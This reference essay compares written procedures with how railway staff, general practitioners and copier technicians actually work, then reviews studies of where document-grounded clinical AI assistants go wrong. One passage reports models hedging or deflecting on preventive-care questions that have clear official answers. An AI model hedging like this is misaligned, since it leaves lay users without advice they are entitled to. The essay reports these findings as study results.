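Between 2019 and 2023, the Korean railway workers' union worked to rule, following written procedures to the letter, 11 times for a total of 178 days. These actions delayed 1,122 trains by an average of 38 minutes, according to figures that the national operator, KORAIL, gave to a member of parliament (Korea Times, 2024).

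1,122 ÷ 178 ≈ 6.3 delayed trains a day

That is very few for a national railway, so the total probably leaves out shorter delays. According to Asia Business Daily's *On the Last Day of the Railroad Union's Lawful Strike*, 39 commuter trains were late by noon on the last day of a protest in June 2023, but 36 of them were only 10 to 20 minutes late. The five-year average could hardly have reached 38 minutes if the total included many trains like these. During another protest, in November 2024, Asia Business Daily reported that 8 of 288 trains were more than 20 minutes late by 8 a.m.

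Small differences in how staff apply a rule can add up. Asia Business Daily's *Seogyo Public Workers' Union Opposes Management's Workforce Reduction Plan* describes a protest in Seoul in which one train left a station after 15 seconds and another stayed for about 30. An extra 15 seconds at each of 30 stops would make a train seven and a half minutes late and hold up the trains behind it. The operator said that day that it had received no complaints from the morning rush. Financial News reported that rush-hour trains ran two to three minutes late during a later protest.

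So output falls, but the trains keep running. *How sensible are rail strikes?*, an article on a rail freight news site, gives the usual explanation, that a railway runs smoothly only because staff "interpret" the rules. The Korean figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because they don't include the number of late trains on an ordinary day, and because staff who want to cause delays can choose the slowest permitted way of doing each step. A rule to check that the doors are clear doesn't specify how long to look, so the protesters have to interpret it too, as Ryle's argument would predict, and they interpret it more strictly than usual.

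The delays also don't show that the usual shortcuts are harmless. One passenger in Seoul said the longer stop made him feel the train was running more safely. He may have been right, and a count of late trains can't show whether he was.

### How two general practices used their guidelines

Doctors rarely work to rule, but researchers can watch them work. For *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, Gabbay and le May (2004) observed two highly regarded English general practices. At the main one, a rural practice they called Lawndale, they observed nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist (who takes blood samples) on and off for two years.

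The researchers sat in on ten of the doctors' consulting sessions, four nurses' clinics and six sets of home visits, and often asked the clinicians afterwards why they had acted as they did. They also went to practice meetings, joined conversations in the coffee room and read the practice's own protocols. They copied statements from their notes onto about 500 Post-it notes and grouped them into themes, then checked their account at an inner-city practice in the north and discussed it with the staff at Lawndale.

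The researchers never saw a clinician follow the steps that advocates of evidence-based medicine recommend: finding the research, appraising it and applying it. They also never saw anyone read a guideline during a consultation, except to point to a laminated one on the wall while explaining something. The doctors estimated that they used the computer's reference systems less than once a week, and then probably to print information for a patient. One said that when a new guideline came in the post, he leafed through it to make sure he didn't need to change anything major. The nurses looked up unfamiliar procedures but rarely went back to them.

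Instead, the clinicians relied on what Gabbay and le May called *mindlines*, or "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". Clinicians built these from training, experience, a little reading and many conversations with colleagues. Patients also influenced them, as did drug company representatives, whom the doctors distrusted but admitted listening to.

Even the practice's written protocols came about this way. The doctor who drafted the heart failure protocol worked mainly from a local hospital's guidelines. She assumed that the team that wrote them, led by a respected cardiologist, had "drawn upon all the evidence". She added points from two published guidelines and from her own clinical practice. At the meeting, her colleagues argued about whether the protocol was practical, matched their experience of their own patients and might bring in more money. They rarely questioned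 the science. Some had assumed that she had used the national standards for heart disease, and they weren't bothered to learn that she hadn't.

A doctor who doesn't open a guideline may still be following it, though, because someone who learned the right dose last year has no need to look it up. Gabbay and le May didn't measure how often treatment matched the guidelines, so their study shows where these doctors got their knowledge but not how good it was. The study also rests mostly on one practice more than twenty years ago, and they knew of other practices where doctors used online information more. On the other hand, the practices they studied were among the best in their areas, and a researcher's presence presumably made people consult guidelines more often than usual.

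*10 years of mindlines* (Wieringa and Greenhalgh, 2015) collected 340 later publications that used the idea or cited the study. Many of these publications lend the idea little support. At least 195 never used the word "mindline", and 133 referred to the idea without developing it. Another 76 mainly used it to explain why clinicians don't follow written guidelines, and in these the idea often meant little more than asking a colleague.

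One of the few studies to describe particular mindlines found harmful ones. Clinicians in Tanzania diagnosed malaria far too often, against national guidelines. They shared three beliefs: malaria is easier to diagnose than the alternatives, it is a more acceptable diagnosis, and missing it is indefensible. Trainees already held these beliefs, so an older colleague's agreement did not provide an independent check. Experience may not have corrected the beliefs either, because a patient who recovers from a virus after taking malaria tablets seems to confirm the diagnosis.

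Wieringa and Greenhalgh are sympathetic to mindlines and argue that clinicians test them against one another's views and against what happens to patients. But they share Gabbay and le May's worry that mindlines can spread "collective folly", and the Tanzanian case suggests the worry is justified.

Mindlines may also be hard to write down. *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* quotes a GP who thought of them as "diffuse, often bending sets of influences" whose effect varied from day to day.

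### The photocopier that gave misleading error codes

The Lawndale doctors could ignore their guidelines partly because they had already absorbed them. Xerox's repair technicians in the 1980s, by contrast, had manuals that were sometimes wrong. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the company's research centre, took the technicians' training course and then followed them at work.

Copier technicians repaired machines that differed in age, wear, surroundings and use, even when they were the same model, and customers caused half the faults. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, writes that the company nevertheless saw the job as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines". On paper, a customer called, a technician drove over, the machine displayed an error code, and the manual explained what the code meant and which part to adjust or replace. In one case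 a copier suddenly began to make very faint copies. The technician found no fault and finally changed the toner because he had nothing else left to try. A user then mentioned having refilled the bottle with toner for a machine that used the opposite electric charge.

*Balancing Act* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) describes the hardest case, a recently installed copier that had never worked properly and gave a different error code each time it failed. The technician followed the procedure for each code, but the machine kept failing, and the codes made no sense together. He called in a specialist, who couldn't understand it either. The two men spent the afternoon running the copier until it crashed, noting its state and running it again, while telling each other about similar faults they had seen. Late in the day, one of the explanations they had been developing fitted everything, and they worked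 out how to fix the machine. Other technicians soon learned the story.

Brand, in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, reproduces and explains one such story from Orr's book. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that a short circuit in a part called a dicorotron no longer burned the board out. Instead, the short circuit shut the machine down and produced the code E053. The manual's instructions for E053 listed certain parts to replace but didn't mention dicorotrons. Two technicians searched for the fault for four hours. They found it only because they kept running the machine until it also displayed a second code, F066, which appeared only now and then. The manual's instructions for F066 led straight to the dicorotrons.

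Brown and Duguid conclude that technicians succeed mainly by departing from the official process, and that following it exactly would soon bring their work to a halt. Orr's stories can't support quite so strong a claim because, according to Brand, technicians never told stories about routine repairs. The stories are therefore mostly about machines that couldn't be fixed by following the manual.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in 1993, when the company gave some technicians laptops with an *expert system*, a program that diagnoses faults from rules its developers wrote. People who used or sponsored it found that it solved the problems it had rules for, but it had no rules for most problems in the field. Orr and the observers he knew saw it solve only one real fault, although he acknowledged that others may have had more success.

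The technicians often left the manuals behind when they went out on a call, but they valued the wiring diagrams, because a diagram that shows how the parts connect helps with faults that nobody foresaw.

### Telling departures apart

The people who ignored a written procedure in these studies had different reasons. The two technicians did it to get the copier working, which was also the purpose of the manual. A nurse who writes a made-up figure in the two o'clock box saves herself a trip but defeats the purpose of the chart. Other departures come from local facts. Suppose a national committee's guideline calls for a scan within an hour, but one hospital's scanner closes at ten in the evening, which the committee couldn't have known. The night doctors there send patients to another hospital, which takes ninety minutes.

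One way to tell them apart is to imagine telling the procedure's author everything the worker knew, and then asking whether she would approve:

- If she approves because she hadn't known something about the place, the departure reflects a *local fact*, which belongs in the site's own documents.
- If she approves because the written step would have defeated its own purpose in this case, the departure is an *adaptation*.
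- If she objects because the step still mattered, the departure is a *convenience*.

The test works well on the copier and the made-up figure, but less well on the scanner. The author would agree that a patient has to go where a scanner is open, but she might also ask why nobody had arranged to staff the nearer one. The reason could be that the present arrangement suits the day staff.

The skipped reading is even harder to classify. Staff think of skipping it as a kindness, but it also saves them a round. The reading is meant to catch the rare patient who gets worse between ten at night and six in the morning. Whoever wrote the protocol might let a patient sleep if he is going home the next day, but not if he had a bowel operation two days ago. The same habit is therefore an adaptation for one patient and a convenience for another.

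The test also depends on the worker's account being right. After a hundred quiet nights, a nurse could sincerely tell the author that skipping the reading is safe, much as engineers took each safe return before *Challenger* as evidence that the shuttle's O-rings were acceptable. A doctor who gives a septic patient less fluid because of his weak heart believes she is adapting the guideline to him, but the evidence doesn't settle whether this helps. Sometimes nobody remembers why a step is there. An author who added a step mainly to protect the hospital from lawsuits might also object to a departure that would be better for the patient.

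### Why people hide workarounds

Xerox's reaction to Orr's study shows why people who find a better way of working might not tell their managers. Orr had found that technicians solved their hardest problems by talking to one another and swapped what they knew over breakfast. According to Brand, many people at headquarters took this as proof that the technicians were wasting the company's time.

If managers wait until after an accident to ask how people really work, a worker who admits to departing from written procedure looks like the cause, even if all her colleagues do the same every day. In court, her departure may count as evidence against her. Where insurers pay doctors for following guidelines, a doctor who honestly records a departure can lose money.

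Others don't realize they are departing from the procedure. Brown and Duguid point out that what people think they do differs from what they really do, so a nurse may honestly tell an auditor that she follows the sheet when she doesn't. Completed forms can also mislead. They give the example of a clerk who tells a customer to leave one outdated box empty and tick another, because the tick will alert somebody in the marketing department. The clerk's colleagues know what the tick means, but anyone else who reads the form will take it literally.

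All this tends to make records overstate compliance. Suppose that the night staff take the two o'clock reading on 70% of nights. When they skip it, they leave the box blank one time in five, and otherwise somebody writes in a plausible figure. (These numbers are invented.)

recorded compliance = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94

An auditor would find 94% recorded compliance. If the manager then reprimanded staff for every blank box, that figure could rise to 100% without anyone taking more readings.

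Records can also omit work that was done, as when a busy nurse checks a dressing and forgets to write it down. But when a form has a compulsory box, staff are mostly under pressure to fill it in, since a complete chart rarely gets anyone into trouble. Measuring the error in a hospital would require comparing the records with an observer's notes, but staff might take more of the readings while being watched.

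### What the official documents would tell an assistant

An assistant given a hospital's official procedures has a description of work as imagined. Unless told otherwise, it will assume that the scanner is available all night, that a nurse takes a reading at two, and that the consultant on the rota answers the phone. Giving it the audit as well could make matters worse, because the audit's 94% would appear to confirm the procedure, even though the people who filled in the charts knew what the procedure required them to write.

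A language model has very probably learned from its training text that people take shortcuts at work, and it would presumably say that hospital staff do too. But it cannot work out from the documents which steps the staff on a particular ward skip, or which of those omissions the author would approve of.

A new nurse starts with much the same official information as the assistant. She corrects it within a few weeks, because colleagues tell her what is different in practice and she sees for herself that the scanner room is dark at night. The assistant keeps relying on the original information until somebody changes the documents or tells it what has changed.

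Written procedure is sometimes a better guide than local practice. An assistant that followed Tanzania's national guidelines would have no colleagues to persuade it that missing malaria is indefensible. If a new nurse asked whether the man two days out from his operation was due a reading at two o'clock, the assistant would say yes, while her colleagues might tell her to let him sleep.

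## Which gaps a document-grounded assistant falls into

A gap in an assistant's documents doesn't always lead to a mistake. The assistant can be right about the two o'clock reading without any information about the ward's habits. The missing knowledge may also be in the model's training text, the user may happen to mention it, or the assistant may ask for it.

### Four conditions for a failure

The test below is this reference's own reasoning, and nobody has validated it. A gap should make an assistant fail when all of these are true:

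1. The retrieved passages don't contain the missing knowledge.
2. The training text doesn't contain it either, or contains too little for the model to recall it reliably.
3. The user's message doesn't reveal it.
4. The assistant doesn't ask for it.

Suppose the outsider on the surgical ward types in the reading of 98 and asks what to do. A good model should have learned in training that a large fall matters even above the sheet's threshold. But neither the sheet nor any textbook gives this patient's usual upper figure, which is about 150, and the outsider probably won't mention it because he doesn't know it matters. The assistant will go wrong unless it asks for the patient's usual reading.

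The chance of failure is the chance that the first condition holds, multiplied by the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on. With invented figures:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

Now suppose the developers tell the model to use only the passages, and it complies. Its training can no longer fill the gap, so the 0.3 becomes 1. If the other figures stay the same:

0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

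The instruction that stops a model from making things up also stops it from supplying what every nurse knows.

The test covers only missing knowledge. An assistant can also retrieve the right sentence and fail to apply it, which is a different fault with different remedies.

### Five predicted errors

Combined with the reasons why protocols leave things out, the test predicts five errors:

1. *Leaving out routine follow-up.* Guideline panels deliberately omit steps that their readers would take anyway, such as repeating a blood test. Textbooks do include them, so this error should be most common in assistants that may use only their passages.
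2. *Applying a rule outside its unstated conditions.* A fluid dose for sepsis may assume a hospital with ventilators, for example. Training text often explains why a rule exists, so a strong model should notice many such cases, but only if the user mentions the unusual fact.
3. *Answering without asking for what an expert would check.* Facts about one patient or one building are in no guideline and no training text. If the user leaves them out, the assistant has to ask.
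4. *Missing local facts.* The scanner's closing time is usually in neither the documents nor the training text, and a newcomer can't mention what he hasn't heard.
5. *Giving a lay reader advice meant for a trained one.* A passage rarely states what its reader must be able to do, and a question doesn't always show who is asking.

### What assistants leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how much harm could follow if a doctor acted directly on an AI system's advice. Its cases come from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Doctors picked out 149 consultations and changed details to protect the patients. Specialists approved 100 of them, ten in each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with altered details that shouldn't affect the advice, which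 makes 1,100 tasks in total.

Eight language models proposed actions a doctor might take in each case, both sensible and harmful. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, and three doctors each rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

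The main comparison covered 20 general models and four clinical tools that answer from retrieved documents. Depending on the system, its advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing at all could have done so in 37%. Even the worst system therefore removed about a third of the danger of inaction, and the best removed most of it:

(37 − 24.6) ÷ 37 ≈ 34%

(37 − 2.9) ÷ 37 ≈ 92%

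These rates come from a chosen set of puzzling outpatient cases, so they don't show how often AI advice harms patients in practice.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the share was higher for weaker systems. Wu and colleagues say that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which fits the first prediction.

The grading exaggerates the problem, though. A program built from language models compared each answer with the list of actions, and it often counted implied steps as omissions. Suppose an assistant advises a doctor to start an antibiotic and see the patient in a week. The doctor will presumably tell the patient to come back sooner if he gets worse, and a colleague giving the same advice might not mention it. By Grice's maxim, leaving it out could even be good writing. Wu and colleagues accept that the omissions matter mainly if a doctor treats the answer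 as complete.

Gaps in guidelines also probably didn't cause most of these omissions. The general models did better when a prompt asked them to be thorough. That prompt contained no advice about the particular patient, so the models must already have had the knowledge they added. By the four-condition test, knowledge that a model has but doesn't mention isn't a gap. The prediction was right about what assistants leave out, but in many cases it was probably wrong about why.

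*Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* shows how much models' scores depend on whether omissions count as errors. Ten models each had to name a single next action, fill in a few fields and justify the choice in at most 50 words. When the researchers scored the answers on those fields, 56.4% fully agreed with the reference. When they also marked answers down for omissions, the figure fell to 45.5%. Most of the omissions concerned surveillance, reassessment, treatment duration or radiotherapy, which the prompt hadn't explicitly asked for. When they marked answers down only for contradicting the reference, agreement was 56.2%.

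### Whether doctors fill in the omissions

Developers often respond to such findings by pointing out that a doctor reads the advice before anyone acts on it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. They wrote two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The order varied, and the same program graded all 606 plans.

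The doctors did better when they could use AI, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They sent an average of only 1.8 messages in the cases where they used it, and they often left out good advice the assistant gave them. If they had added everything the assistant suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both they and the assistant did.

So the doctors and the assistant made different mistakes, and each could have corrected some of the other's. That partly supports the idea that a trained reader fills the gaps, but it also suggests that a trained reader creates new ones. The strict grading applied to the doctors too, though, and a doctor may leave "explain the side effects" out of a written plan because she always does it. These were also questions the doctors would normally have referred to a specialist, so they may have been less able to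 spot what was missing than in their own field.

### Whether answering from documents helps

The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe harm in NOHARM, with no clear differences among them. They also lost less accuracy than the general models when irrelevant details of a case changed. These results count against the idea that grounding an assistant in documents makes it more likely to fall into gaps. They are still consistent with the test, because retrieved text fills some gaps and the tools don't seem to only quote it. The tools' developers had also written instructions suited to clinical advice, which Wu and colleagues suspect is why the prompt that helped general models made the clinical tools worse.

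Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They compared two widely used clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better. The clinical tools were weaker on completeness and awareness of context, where we might expect gaps in their documents to show.

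*Nature Medicine* published a later version with newer models in June 2026, and both companies attacked it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the objection that general models may have learned the answers to the public test questions during training. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer of the first version wrote that it had "fundamental flaws". In response to the reviewers, the researchers added 100 questions based on real doctors' queries and had physicians judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models also did better on these questions. The independent experts in Spichak's article found this added test the most convincing part of the study, though one thought general models benefit from sounding more fluent.

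OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which the researchers rejected. The evidence in the company's favor has a similar weakness. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, 2026), 149 physicians judged answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Spichak reports that a preprint, apparently this one, found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, and that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians. Doctors may also have chosen to ask OpenEvidence the kind of question it answers well.

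NOHARM is the more relevant study because it scored omissions directly and used whole cases. It gives some reason to think that good retrieval reduces omissions. The other studies are disputed, so it is unclear whether this holds for other questions and tools.

### When the guideline does contain the answer

Retrieval can also create a gap by leaving out recommendations that the guideline contains. Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, tested GPT-5.2 with 52 questions about a Canadian guideline on concussion in children. When a search program supplied the three best-matching recommendations, the answers cited 36% of the recommendations needed for a complete answer. With five, they cited 47%, but about a fifth of the citations were irrelevant. Given the whole guideline, the model cited every recommendation it needed and no others,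 though a typical answer took 45 seconds instead of 25.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the shortfall. If the model cited every recommendation it received, then a typical question needed about eight:

3 × 1.00 ÷ 0.360 ≈ 8.3

5 × 0.789 ÷ 0.473 ≈ 8.3

A search that returns five recommendations cannot fully answer a question that needs eight. Lewis and colleagues' system was much better at finding passages in the NICE guidelines, but each of its test questions came from a single passage, and a real question may need several. The concussion study is only a small pilot with an untuned search program. The researchers also used an earlier chatbot's answers and clinicians' corrections to decide what a complete answer needed, so the perfect score for the whole guideline is probably too high.

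Models also fail to use recommendations that they can recognise. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a test called CPGBench, which uses 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. A language model wrote a conversation around each recommendation. In one task, a model had to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In another, the model had to continue the conversation after the researchers removed the part that applied the recommendation.

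The models recognised 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. Two of them make the difference especially clear:

| Model | Recognised | Followed | Named the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.4% | 21.8% | 5.3% |

Both recognised the same share, yet GPT-5 followed almost three times as many. Whatever the small model lacked, it wasn't familiarity with the guidelines.

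The result is a reason not to blame every bad answer on a gap in the documents, but it isn't evidence about gaps themselves, because every recommendation in the test was written down. The models also had to rely on their training, so they weren't document-grounded assistants. All eight date from between April 2024 and August 2025, and current models would very likely do better. A reply can also be sensible without including the one recommendation the researchers were looking for.

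Supplying the guideline doesn't always solve the problem either, at least for small models. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues gave two eight-billion-parameter models the relevant guideline and asked for the conclusion it prescribed. The models agreed with the reference 83% and 74% of the time. When the models only extracted the patient's details and ordinary code followed the guideline's branches, agreement rose to 96% and 92%, so most of the errors came from following the written instructions badly.

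### Asking for what is missing

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested the third prediction most directly. They wrote 20 difficult cases of blood cancer and gave 32 models only the opening of each. A model had to request any further test result or piece of history, one at a time, before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and long-term treatment.

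The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, even though that round included the genetic results that determine treatment. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the last.

Models that gathered more of the information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Variation in information gathering is therefore associated with about half the variation in scores between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Stronger models may be better at both, so asking more questions might raise a weak model's score by less than this suggests.

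The models' written reasoning gave little sign of what they had missed. Researchers rated 91% of the explanations they could score as high quality on a clinical reasoning scale. An explanation can make good sense of the facts a model has without showing that the model stopped looking for more too soon.

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause, because most published cases present facts that have already been collected. A case report describes the genetic test and its result, but seldom the decision to order it. They also point out that models tend to perform worse as a conversation gets longer, which may explain the poor results in the last round.

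Document-grounded assistants may well do worse than these models, which were not answering from guidelines. In the blood cancer test, the models were explicitly invited to ask questions, whereas the system built on the NICE guidelines searches and then answers, with no step at which it could ask any.

In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models interviewed simulated patients based on health records. Most of the models missed past medical history more often than any other topic, and they often failed to ask about allergies. An assistant would need to ask about past history to learn that the man on the surgical ward usually has an upper blood pressure figure of 150. Some models also asked questions that the simulated patient had already answered, so a longer interview isn't necessarily more complete.

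A study of 21 models on 29 standard cases found the same contrast between complete and incomplete information. According to Medical Economics, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information, but they failed to produce a suitable list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers ran the study, says models struggle at the open-ended start of a case. The models scored between 64% and 78% on the researchers' overall measure, and newer ones generally did better.

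Exam questions are less useful for studying this problem. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice medical questions with "insufficient information". Some of the five models rarely chose it and confidently picked a wrong answer instead. But the information about the patient was as complete as before, so a model that worked out the diagnosis could reasonably have objected to every option, including the new one.

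The researchers also added warnings that clinical details might be missing, though they had removed none. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% whatever the warning. It may have failed to take the warning into account, or it may have correctly assessed the information as sufficient.

### Noticing that a rule no longer fits

To avoid applying a rule where its unstated conditions don't hold, an assistant has to recognize when a new fact changes the decision. Medical educators measure this skill in trainees with a *script concordance test*. The trainee reads a short case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then learns one more fact and says whether it makes the proposal more or less appropriate. Experts answer the same questions and often disagree with each other.

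The usual scoring gives partial credit for less popular answers. Suppose six of ten experts say a new fact makes a blood clot more likely, three say it changes nothing and one says it makes a clot less likely. The most popular answer, "more likely", earns one point, "no change" earns 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and "less likely" earns 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17.

PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a set of 750 such questions that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025 for testing AI. Models often did worse than senior residents, doctors near the end of their specialist training, and AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, did worse than the ordinary GPT-4o despite doing better on other medical tests.

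These models are now old, and the test measures agreement with a panel of experts rather than whether the models are right about patients. Training on patients' outcomes would aim at the latter. The results show that models once had trouble judging how much a fact should matter, but they are weak evidence of whether current models do.

More recently, NOHARM found that every system did worse on variants of the test cases, even though doctors had confirmed that the changed details shouldn't affect the advice. A model swayed by an irrelevant detail may also overlook a relevant one, but NOHARM didn't test that.

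One of their examples belongs with the failures to follow a guideline, though it looks like a rule applied outside its conditions. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with preventive drugs and a slower drip, as a doctor might after a mild reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, citing guidance to stop the drug after a reaction this serious, so the condition Gemini missed was a written one.

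The closest evidence outside medicine is Jiang and colleagues' building designs, many of which passed every check in the search but failed a later one. This isn't a direct test of an assistant either, because the researchers could write down the missing checks and the program was minimising concrete rather than answering a question.

### Advice that reaches a patient

A system that advises patients can't rely on a trained reader. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. The following month, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* announced the first independent evaluation of it. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. According to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage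 recommendations*, the system recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

ChatGPT was also more likely to give less urgent advice when a message played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of such advice were 11.7 times as high, which would turn a 10% chance into about 57%. Triage nurses hear "it's probably nothing" every day and learn not to rely on it.

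*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the 52% figure look much less solid. The original instructions made the system choose one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message and forbade it to ask questions. In terms of the four-condition test, these instructions ruled out two of the ways an assistant might fill a gap. The figure also rests on four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each appeared in 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers weren't urgent enough. The system got one of the four basic versions wrong.

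Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tried the same four cases on six other models. With the original instructions, 8 of 48 answers (17%) weren't urgent enough. When the models received an ordinary message from a patient and could answer freely, 50% of answers were graded as not urgent enough, but all of those had recommended care the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders put them in the less urgent category.

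In addition, 60% of the free answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something he should check or report. This counts somewhat against the third prediction, because the models did look for missing information when they were allowed to. But the patient has to do the checking. "Go to hospital now if your breathing gets worse" is clear to a nurse, who knows what worse breathing looks like, but a frightened person with asthma may wait too long. The study graded what the models wrote, so it can't show whether patients could have followed it.

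Models can also be too cautious with the public. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared answers about screening and other preventive care with the recommendations of an official American panel. Agreement was highest where the panel left the decision to doctor and patient. Where the panel had taken a definite position, the models often hedged or told the user to look for more information. Agreement improved when the researchers made the models use the panel's grades. A lay reader who asks a question with a clear answer may therefore get an "it depends" that is more useful to someone trained to decide.

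None of this directly tests the fifth prediction. A direct test would give lay people and nurses the same accurate answer and compare how well each group acted on it.

### Local facts

The prediction about local facts is the safest of the five, because neither searching nor training can supply facts that nobody has written down. The assistant can rightly tell the user to check local arrangements, but it can't tell them where to send the patient.

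Researchers tend to remove local facts from their tests because an answer that is right in only one hospital is hard to grade fairly. For NOHARM, specialists from different institutions revised cases and recommendations partly so that the advice would apply beyond one institution. That is sensible in a general test, but the published error rates then exclude mistakes about local facts.

In CPGBench, the models recognised most of the content of the recommendations but could name the source of at most 29.7% of them. A model that recalls a rule without its source may not be able to tell which country it comes from, which matters when national guidelines conflict, as they do on fluid for sepsis. Retrieval should help, because the retrieved passage usually comes with the name of its guideline.

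A researcher could easily test this directly in one hospital by asking the assistant at eleven at night where to send a patient for a scan, then comparing its answer with what the night doctors do.

### How well the predictions hold up

The confidence ratings below are this reference's own judgements. They apply to assistants like those in the studies, most of which used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

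| Prediction | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out routine follow-up | Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up over 80% of severe errors, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Strict grading inflated the count, and retrieval tools did better than general models. | High that it happens, low that gaps in guidelines are the main cause |
| Applies a rule outside its unstated conditions | No direct test. Older models did poorly on script concordance tests, and building designs passed the checks in a search but failed others. | Low to moderate |
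| Answers without asking for what an expert would check | Braitsch and colleagues found that models obtained 57% of the available information at first and 26% in the last round. Models in *AIPatient Arena* often missed past medical history. In free text, models often did ask patients to check something. | High for difficult cases, moderate for everyday questions |
| Misses local facts | No direct test. The prediction follows from the facts being unwritten, and NOHARM's design excluded them. | High that it happens, but nobody has measured how often |
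| Gives a lay reader advice meant for a trained one | No direct test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that errors in triage depended heavily on the format of the answer, and that much of the advice left patients to do the checking. | Low to moderate |

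## Ways of supplying what documents omit

An assistant can't find the surgical patient's usual blood pressure or the scanner's closing time by searching better, because neither is in its documents. The missing knowledge has to come from other sources, such as what experts say, how they correct other people's work, what they decide, what happens to patients afterwards, or what the user adds when asked.

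### Asking experts what they know

The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s interviewed a specialist, turned her answers into if-then rules, ran the program on some cases and went back to her with the failures. *Knowledge Engineering*, a textbook chapter from the period, calls this *knowledge acquisition*. It was so slow and difficult that it became known as the "knowledge bottleneck", a term *Learning Linear Causal Models* traces to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum in 1977.

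The resulting rules also left things out. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that programs such as Mycin, which diagnosed infections and suggested drugs, often didn't specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. A specialist may not think to say that a rule applies only to adults if nobody asks her about children.

Part of the trouble lies in the question. "How do you recognise a sick patient?" invites an answer from a textbook. The *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and two colleagues published in 1989, asks about one real and preferably difficult incident. The interviewer goes over it several times:

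1. The expert tells the story from beginning to end.
2. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark each point where she made a decision.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered doing.
4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if the reading had been normal? What would a beginner have done?

If asked "What made you take the pressure again?", the ward nurse would probably mention both the cold hands and the usual figure of 150.

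In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter described using the critical decision method to interview nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses often suspected an infection before tests showed one, and tended to call this intuition. The interviews produced a list of signs, more than a third of which weren't in the medical literature of the time. So experts can describe some knowledge that seems impossible to put into words if they are asked better questions. The list is less useful to a beginner, who still has to learn what poor colour looks like in a premature baby. An expert who already knows how the case ended may also misremember why she acted.

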